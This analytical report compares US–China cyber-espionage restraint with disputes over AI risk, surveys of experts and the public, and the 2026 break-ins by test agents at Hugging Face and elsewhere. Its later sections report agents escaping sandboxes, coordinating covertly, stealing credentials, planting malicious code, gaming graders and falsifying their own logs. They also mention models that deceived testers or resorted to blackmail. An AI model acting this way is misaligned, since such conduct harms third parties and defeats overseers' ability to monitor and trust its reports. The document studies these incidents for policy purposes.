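The hacking also continued after the pledge. Between then and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group broke into an American software company in 2012, returned in 2014 to package data on navigation projects, and came back in early 2016 to look at files on one of those projects, though it took nothing that time. These cases don't prove that Beijing broke the pledge, because FireEye could not tell how many of the groups took orders from the government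 or what anyone meant to do with the data.

### From the pledge to 2026

In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the satellite-navigation company Trimble for commercial gain. A year later Reuters quoted Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, as saying that the question of China's compliance was "not black and white" but that China was now "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He also said that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015. Bloomberg reported him as saying that China's behaviour had worsened over the previous year and that Washington might impose sanctions. Later that month USTR (2018), the office that runs American trade policy, said that China had not fundamentally changed its unfair practices on technology and intellectual property.

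By American accounts, China largely kept the agreement for about two years. Joyce's two remarks are compatible, since the number of attacks could have risen again while staying well below its old level. The Trump administration was fighting a trade war with China when it made these accusations, so it had reason to interpret the evidence in the worst way. But security companies were reporting new attacks too, including FireEye, which had documented the decline.

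Since then the dispute has widened beyond trade secrets. Recorded Future's *Charting China's Climb as a Leading Global Cyber Power* (2023) describes Chinese state hackers as stealthier and better coordinated than five years earlier. In February 2024 American agencies warned that a group they call Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport operators, and had kept access to some for at least five years, so that China could disrupt them in a war. Later that year they accused another Chinese group of breaking into American telephone companies. China denies such charges and makes similar ones, accusing the NSA in 2025 of hacking its national time service. The pledge does not forbid any of this, because it covers only hacking meant to help companies compete.

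The ministers held their dialogue three times under Obama, and the broader one that replaced it in 2017 lapsed after one meeting. Neither government seems to have formally withdrawn the pledge. The channel Washington announced in September 2026 is for incidents involving AI.

### Learning or bargaining

The 2015 agreement counts against the strong version of the case against learning, that rivals learn only after a disaster frightens them both. No such disaster had happened, and the two countries did not even share the danger, since American companies were losing secrets to Chinese ones. But an agreement is evidence of learning only if at least one government came to see its interests differently, and a government may also sign under pressure from its rival.

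Bargaining alone could produce both the restraint and its decline. A government that weighs only gains and penalties will steal secrets when they are worth more than the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the extra penalty for being caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the secrets are worth 10, the extra penalty is 40 and the chance of being caught is one half. The expected penalty is 20, so the government does not steal. If it then hands the work to better hackers and the chance falls to one in five, the expected penalty falls to 8 and the government steals again. The same happens if the chance stays at one half but the extra penalty falls to 15 because the rival is already imposing tariffs and restrictions for other reasons.

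These changes correspond to the two explanations that Segal and Laskai offer for the return of Chinese hacking. Beijing may never have meant to give up commercial espionage and "just intended to stop getting caught", so it moved the work from easily detected army units to more skilled operators in the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service. Or it may have meant to keep the pledge while relations were good, then concluded after the Trump administration's tariffs and investment restrictions that it had little left to gain by doing so. Neither explanation implies that Chinese leaders came to see theft as dangerous to China.

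Public exposure of the hacking worked differently from the fallout measurements of the 1950s, which showed each superpower some of the harm its own tests were doing to its own people. Mandiant and the prosecutors told Americans what had happened to their companies, but Beijing already had the means to find out what its own hackers were doing. It could learn how much Washington was able to see and how far Washington would go in response. If that knowledge led Beijing to hack more quietly, this was simple learning in Nye's sense. The superpowers similarly moved their nuclear tests underground, although the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, while the 2015 pledge forbade the theft.

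There are some signs of deeper learning. China had dismissed the American distinction between spying for security and stealing for companies as hypocritical. After 2015 it accepted the distinction in a G20 statement and in similar agreements with Britain, Australia and Canada, although none of those three countries could threaten it as the United States could. But promises are easy to make, and Segal and Laskai report that Chinese hackers later attacked companies in Australia, Japan and Europe. Xi's reforms may be better evidence. In 2011 Nye had described political control over the Chinese military as strong but operational control as weak. If Xi curbed his hackers partly because they might drag him into unwanted quarrels, he had learned something like what the superpowers learned about controlling their weapons. He would have learned it as much from trouble at home as from anything the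 Americans did.

The case only half confirms Nye's idea that rivals learn through repeated dealings. Penalties and talks produced a limit on espionage without a crisis, and sooner than he expected. But rivals learn restraint this way only while each side expects good conduct to bring better treatment later. Obama tied his threat of sanctions to hacking and to a date, and Xi could remove it by making the pledge. The 2018 tariffs punished China for a long list of complaints, so it could not have ended them just by keeping its hackers away from American companies.

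## The dispute over how dangerous AI is

When American and Chinese officials negotiated the hacking pledge in 2015, they disputed who was stealing files but not what a stolen file was. The danger of AI is less clearly defined. The term can refer to a criminal planning an attack with a chatbot, a system that nobody can switch off, a war that begins by mistake, or graduates who cannot find a first job. Some of these harms have begun, while others are hypothetical and involve machines that nobody has built. A government can take one seriously and dismiss another, so two governments that both worry about AI may be worrying about different things.

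### Four dangers and the evidence for each

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from online crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a regular survey of experts. That total covers crime with and without AI. The experts expected recorded losses in 2031 to reach $46 billion if AI improves slowly and $70 billion, about 50% more, if it improves rapidly.

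Biological misuse is more frightening, but the evidence for it is thinner. Scientists already use AI to help design viruses, but no one is known to have caused an outbreak that way. The dispute is over the steps between a design and an epidemic. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagines a much cleverer system tricking a person into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replies that a virus is like a Lego model without instructions, because the order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right. If a good design were enough, he says, "drug design would be very easy". His objection is strong for an amateur with a chatbot but weaker for a state laboratory, which has people who know the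 missing steps.

Researchers have small pieces of evidence that humans could lose control of AI, but predicting that outcome from them requires a very large extrapolation. Models have deceived their testers in Anthropic's stress tests and resorted to blackmail in simulations. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes an experiment in which a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its training broke out of a simulated enclosure, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to finish its task. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face. But these systems were pursuing narrow tasks and their makers could still shut them down, whereas people fear an AI that nobody can shut down.

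The International AI Safety Report (2026), which more than 100 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February, five months before that attack. AI Governance Tracker's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, classes the evidence on loss of control as uncertain. According to the summary, existing systems lacked the abilities to escape human control altogether but were improving in the relevant areas. Some could also tell a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed how to assess this risk as a subject for research.

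An error in a warning system has already raised the risk of war by miscalculation, though that system was much simpler than today's AI. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way, and a duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. Armies now use AI to help choose targets, and David Krueger, who runs a non-profit concerned with AI, told the Los Angeles Times that people already delegate decisions "like who to kill in a war" to it. In an experiment published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of invented countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in a few runs they used nuclear weapons. No government is known to have gone to war because an AI system misled it, and the models in the experiment, unlike real leaders, had no staff to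 contradict them.

Effects on work and institutions are the easiest to observe but perhaps the hardest to attribute to AI. According to the AI Governance Tracker's summary, the safety report found no effect on total employment so far but declining demand for young workers in occupations such as writing. Economists disagree considerably about how many jobs AI will eventually displace. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* reports that early findings link dependence on AI tools to weaker critical thinking. Larger fears here are also extrapolations. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts the chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 at about 25 per cent if AI progresses rapidly.

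### The case for alarm and the case against

The argument about extinction reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend (alignment), then put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said that the risk from the models then available was low, so his estimate concerns later models.

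They argue that AI systems will soon be able to do AI research and help build better systems, which will build better ones in turn, too quickly for people to check the results. Hubinger says that nobody yet has a plan for aligning a system much smarter than its makers, and Coxon adds that competition keeps any one company from waiting for such a plan. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

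Sceptics can accept that AI is improving quickly and still doubt the dangers others predict. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments. She is right that no one can test the last step of the argument for danger in advance, but some of the earlier steps can be tested. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 12 September that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one in July "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Evaluators could test his prediction by trying such agents against a closed copy of ordinary networks.

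Such tests may not end the dispute. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together forecasters who were worried about AI and forecasters who were not, to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change people's minds. In the median pair, the two sides' estimates of an existential catastrophe were 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the answer to one of the best questions would be expected to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen later, or what sort of thing an advanced AI system would be.

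Critics also suspect the motives of the companies that issue warnings. A company that calls its product dangerous enough to end the world also advertises how powerful the product is, and rules written in a panic may suit large companies that can afford to comply with them. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprints Coxon's answer, "This is not a marketing stunt". He claimed that executives soften their language in public and sound more frightened in private. According to Common Dreams, his colleague Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that the most senior employees tend to be the most concerned. President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He seems to have meant this as a reason for suspicion, but it is also a reason to think they are sincere.

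Sincere people can still be biased. In a series of interviews with current and former laboratory staff, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, notes that its makers admit safety staff are over-represented in it. Self-interest does not explain everyone's views, however. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. He calls a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, but also says, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

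Some critics object less to the claim that AI could cause human extinction than to the attention it receives. They argued in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a Scientific American article about an earlier poll of researchers, that speculation about extinction distracts people from discrimination, loss of privacy and threats to workers' rights. Such speculation could distract people whether or not it is sound.

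### What experts answered

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. The fourth round appeared in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but its respondents had answered in December 2024, before most of the events that alarmed the public. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, and 2,052 replied. AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes that wording from the 2023 round, when the median answer was 5 per cent.

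The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes computer scientists, people from industry, economists and think-tank staff. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Wave 2* (2025) reports that an earlier round had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their judgements after seeing the group's. The surveys defined disaster differently.

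| Survey | Who answered | What counted as a disaster | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 1,489 AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no time limit | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, May–June 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
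| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, superforecasters and public, May–June 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from an AI-driven event, by 2050 | Medians 62%, 70% and 35% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 experts, late 2025 | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, 2025–2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

Answers varied widely around the medians. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the AI Impacts respondents said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more, and concludes that the field "can’t agree on anything". That difference could decide a government's policy. In the game described earlier, D is the chance of disaster multiplied by the harm, and joint restraint becomes attractive when D is more than 2. Suppose the harm is 40, which is again an invented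 number. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, D is 0.4 and a government would race. If it is 10 per cent, D is 4 and the government would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same.

Hanania's conclusion is nonetheless too sweeping. Of the same researchers, 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety, and 83 per cent thought AI's help in spreading false information was a cause for substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The figure for powerful AI with badly set goals was 46 per cent. They split almost evenly on the speed of development over the next five years, with 34 per cent wanting it faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent unchanged.

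The low response rate weakens any claim about the whole profession. But just over half of the 1,489, about 760 published researchers, gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, so at least that many hold this view even if nobody who ignored the invitation does. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably under-represents staff at the leading companies, because they publish less and less at the conferences it draws on.

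Survey results depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question and got a median answer of around 50 per cent, ten times the figure researchers gave in 2023. Wording matters almost as much. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every *occupation*, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns about both problems and suggests that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field.

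Forecasters also have to guess how governments will react. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a low chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules first. A minister who took that forecast as a reason to do nothing would undermine it. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest.

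A more recent survey of 103 researchers is too small to settle much. The publication Cybernews ran it between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most thought the main risks came from how people would use it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what appears to be the same survey and reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development.

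### What Americans and Chinese answered

Most Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, days after Coxon resigned. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Forty-eight per cent wanted to pause development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about extinction, but 58 per cent of Democratic voters wanted a pause, compared with 44 per cent of Republicans.

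In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) compares this with the finding that 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

These answers seem inconsistent with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where the public put the chance of an AI event that kills just 50 people at 35 per cent, far below the experts' figure. But the respondents and the tasks were different. People can choose "somewhat likely" to express unease, while giving a percentage and a date requires a prediction. Public opinion on extinction may be a good guide to how Americans feel about AI and which politicians they will listen to, even if it isn't a forecast.

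The Chinese public has been more optimistic about AI in general than the American public. In a 2024 Ipsos poll of more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population, and people in an authoritarian state may be careful with pollsters. The question was also about everyday products, not catastrophe. But if the gap is real, an American president who took up the extinction warnings would please many voters, while Chinese leaders face less public pressure to do so.

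### The positions of Washington and Beijing

In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration declared that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance", and Trump promised to win it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump is undermining his own 'action plan' for AI, experts say* (2025). Bengio told the newspaper that such competition creates "dangerous incentives to cut corners on safety".

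When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026 and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him, Trump attacked the idea. Salon's *“Hoax”* (2026) quotes him calling himself "the Hoax Buster" and comparing the fear that AI would destroy the world to climate change and his two impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* reports that in the same series of posts he claimed the administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which suggests he saw some danger.

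His government had in fact used export controls in June to cut off foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most advanced models. Such an order treats AI as a valuable weapon that outsiders might take or misuse. It makes little sense as a precaution against loss of control, because losing control of AI would be just as dangerous if Americans were using it.

Trump softened his position on controls within weeks. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal safeguards and outside auditors, but he also promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. He had accepted some guardrails without conceding that the danger was real. Members of Congress from both parties proposed going further. One bill would require the largest developers to submit to independent evaluation and report serious incidents, and another, from Senator Bernie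 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence outright. Congress left to campaign for the midterm elections without passing either bill.

Chinese officials object to fearmongering about AI, but official Chinese documents describe loss of control in terms similar to Hubinger's. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024, lists the possibility that AI systems will one day copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from people. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. These are guidelines, not laws, and they commit the government to little. But they make it hard to argue that Chinese officials are unaware of the problem or regard it as an American invention.

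Beijing's objection to fearmongering probably has more to do with the motives it suspects behind the warnings. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for AI to stay under human control and opposes efforts to obstruct other countries' development of AI. To Beijing, a warning that comes with export controls on chips can look like a pretext for such obstruction. China and the United States have publicly agreed about one narrow danger. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

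### Who gains and who suffers first

The people most exposed to AI's harms are generally not the people who profit from it. The Delphi experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and developers and governments to be the most responsible for prevention. Young writers may lose work before senior ones do. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought that old computer systems would favour attackers, which puts hospitals and small towns that cannot afford new ones at risk. Many countries with no stake in the AI companies would share the damage from an escaped system or an engineered virus.

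Countries that build frontier AI can weigh its gains against these harms, and how they do so depends partly on whether they think they are ahead or behind. In the earlier game, a government that believes it is behind might value joint restraint at 3 instead of 4, because stopping would make its inferiority permanent. Racing alone still brings 6 − D, so this government prefers joint restraint only when D is above 3, while an equal would prefer it when D is above 2. A government that thinks D is 2.5 would therefore consider stopping if it felt level with its rival but would race if it felt behind, even if it were neither careless nor ignorant.

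The Soviet Union was behind the United States in nuclear weapons when it rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946. Chinese officials could similarly see a trap in a global slowdown that American companies propose while they lead. A country that is behind may also reason that a loss of control will probably happen first in a rival's more advanced laboratory. This should not reassure it much, since software crosses borders, but it may delay concern.

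The leading country has its own reasons to keep going. Many American experts believed in 2025 that whichever country lost the race would never catch up. Suppose that a government which holds back while its rival races therefore loses a further 6. Without this loss, a government at D = 5 had to think its rival at least 50 per cent likely to show restraint before it would do the same. With the loss, the threshold rises to 75 per cent, or (3 + 6) / (1 + 6 + 5). So the belief that the race can be lost for good makes both sides harder to reassure, and it can do so even when both fully accept the danger. The belief may also be false, as the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima.

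### What fallout had and AI lacks

Fallout was also disputed and uneven, but scientists could measure it. People who disagreed about how many would die could at least agree on how much strontium was in the milk, and multiply that by their own estimates of the risk.

AI has no such unit, though engineers can measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. This is closer to a bomb's yield than to the radiation dose in a child's tooth, because it measures the system's power rather than anyone's exposure. Nobody knows how to convert an hour on METR's scale into a number of deaths, or whether the conversion would be the same for fraud as for a virus.

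Expert surveys differ widely even in what they count as a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute set its threshold at either 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Delphi study used the same damage figure but set the number of deaths at a million, 20,000 times as many. An expert could therefore give both surveys a high probability of disaster while thinking of an expensive computer failure that killed nobody.

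Scientists could also trace strontium-90 to the bombs. Tracing a lost job or a hacked hospital to AI is much harder. Employers may stop hiring junior writers because of AI, because interest rates are high or because business is bad, and they may blame AI for a decision they would have made anyway. Intruders who use AI leave much the same traces as intruders who don't, so governments that already disagreed about who was behind a hack would also have to agree on whether the hackers used AI.

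Scientists who doubted the estimates of leukaemia from fallout could argue about the records of patients who had fallen ill. No comparable records exist for human extinction from AI. A 10 per cent chance of extinction refers to a single event, so researchers cannot collect more cases to find out whether 10 per cent was closer to the truth than 1 per cent.

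## The AI agent break-ins of 2026

There is no record of an AI catastrophe, but in the summer of 2026 companies began to publish records of smaller failures. The best known involved AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and data, although nobody had told the agents to attack a real company.

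### What the agents did

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof. The agents were meant to work separately in sealed test environments without internet access, but many found ways to leave messages for one another and get online. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, which posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the three investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

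Faults in the test contributed to the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Some tasks were impossible because of errors in the test. The agents soon worked out how to produce the codes without solving the tasks, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the grading system would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grading worked. OpenAI had not set up a check on how the agents got the codes, so the attack did not raise their scores.

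IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. The intruders were inside the company's systems for roughly two and a half days. They obtained passwords and other credentials, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to such tests.

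OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six runs, the earliest in April, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of one of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open.

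The three models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of data at a company that shared its name with the test's fictional target, and it continued after recognising in its reasoning that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real computers. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the date as 2026. A newer research model stopped its attack when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic found this encouraging but warned against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated cases.

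The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found similar behaviour in its own tests that July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer or another maintainer recognised the attempt and refused the code.

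Meta has also said its systems broke into places they should not have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI's agents were also involved in incidents at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and on Australian government websites. His office says agents gained unauthorized access to government databases holding sensitive health information, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has yet tested these claims.

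### Measuring and tracing the break-ins

These events were far easier to measure than most of the AI dangers that experts argue about. Computers log what agents do, and the agents' written reasoning often gives a reason for each step. Investigators could also count how often things went wrong:

| Tests | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review of its own tests | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
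| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |

The shares differ so widely because the tests were run under different conditions. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to find out the most that the models could do. Anthropic's review covered many kinds of test, and in most of them the agents were not supposed to be able to reach the internet. AISI says that it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is outside its tests. The logs therefore provide good counts of what happened, but a minister could not use them to estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use or with next year's models.

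The logs were also not fully reliable. Some agents had looked for ways to alter the record of their own actions because they expected the grading system to read it. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to other AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". If agents get better at falsifying their records, this kind of danger will become harder to see as it grows, a problem that did not arise with strontium-90.

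Outsiders also depended on OpenAI for the evidence. The three investigators spent six days at its offices, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They declined payment but accepted free use of its models. They admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. In the 1950s, by contrast, a Japanese laboratory could measure fallout from American tests in a fish without asking the Atomic Energy Commission.

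Hugging Face detected the attack before it knew who was responsible. On 16 July it announced that "an autonomous AI agent" had broken in and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI identified its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he strongly believed that OpenAI had not acted with malicious intent. A government whose hospitals or banks suffered such an attack might respond differently during those five days. If it traced the attack to a company in a rival country, it would have little reason to believe that nobody had ordered the attack.

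### Late disclosure

The organisations running the tests often took weeks or months to understand what had happened.

| Event | When it happened | When the organisation running the test understood it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents message one another and get online | From mid-May | A team saw signs in late May, but senior staff did not grasp their importance until July | August |
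| Attack on Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Actions in AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | August |

OpenAI had a chance to stop its agents before the attack. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed an internal service, its security team removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the agents' first message board. The people leading the response did not know what their colleagues had seen in May, and the company restarted its tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running on these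 tests. The company has since studied the July transcripts closely, so this may overstate what its monitors would have caught at the time.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the intrusion. If OpenAI had not published its account, Anthropic might not have looked, and those organisations might never have known. This is a modest example of how one company's disclosure can reveal a danger at another.

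The number of incidents is still in dispute. California's complaint says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told state investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. The larger figure covers agents acting outside their limits during tests, so it does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI says that it has cooperated with the state and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

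The two sides also disagree about who noticed the Hugging Face attack first. OpenAI says its monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and that it connected this activity to the attack the next day and told Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. Internal messages could probably settle this, and the state has already demanded documents.

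### Loss of control or careless testing

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies". It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state's lawyers have a reason to prefer this reading, since it is easier to hold a company responsible for an accident it should have expected. Anthropic also has an interest in how it describes its own incidents, which it calls closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment.

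The tests were careless. OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it applies to its products. When it later tested a model with the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software, the model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. AISI admits that in some runs its instructions wrongly suggested that the task could not be done within its intended scope, and that it had not told the agents to leave real people alone.

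But careless testing explains only part of what the agents did. AISI found unsanctioned behaviour even in some runs where the agent had all it needed to solve the task properly. At OpenAI, some agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and joined anyway, while others on the same message board refused. One wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." A better sandbox would have contained all of them, but the first group would still have been willing to break out if it saw a way.

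The security writer Bruce Schneier takes a middle position in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). He calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. An employee of Hugging Face similarly told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists reasons to play down the attack, including that AI systems have cheated on tests for years, but argues that people who see anything less than a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point. The blogger thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, blames both the models and a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure". He seems right that both can be at fault. The absence of malice is not much comfort, because few researchers who fear a loss of control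 think it requires malice.

The choice between the two readings matters because it determines how much anyone should learn from the break-ins. Suppose a government starts by thinking there is a 4 per cent chance that AI will escape human control and cause a disaster, and puts the harm at 40, as in the earlier illustration. Its perceived danger, D, is 1.6, so it would race. If AI really is on course for such a disaster, let the chance of seeing break-ins like these by now be 90 per cent. The result then depends on how likely the government thinks they would have been anyway:

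- **Careless testing would often produce them.** If the chance is 60 per cent without any deeper problem, the 4 per cent rises only to about 6 per cent (0.036 / 0.612). D becomes about 2.4, and the government would have to be 89 per cent sure of its rival's restraint before holding back.
- **Careless testing would rarely produce them.** If the chance is 10 per cent, the 4 per cent rises to about 27 per cent (0.036 / 0.132). D becomes about 11, and the government would need to be only 25 per cent sure.

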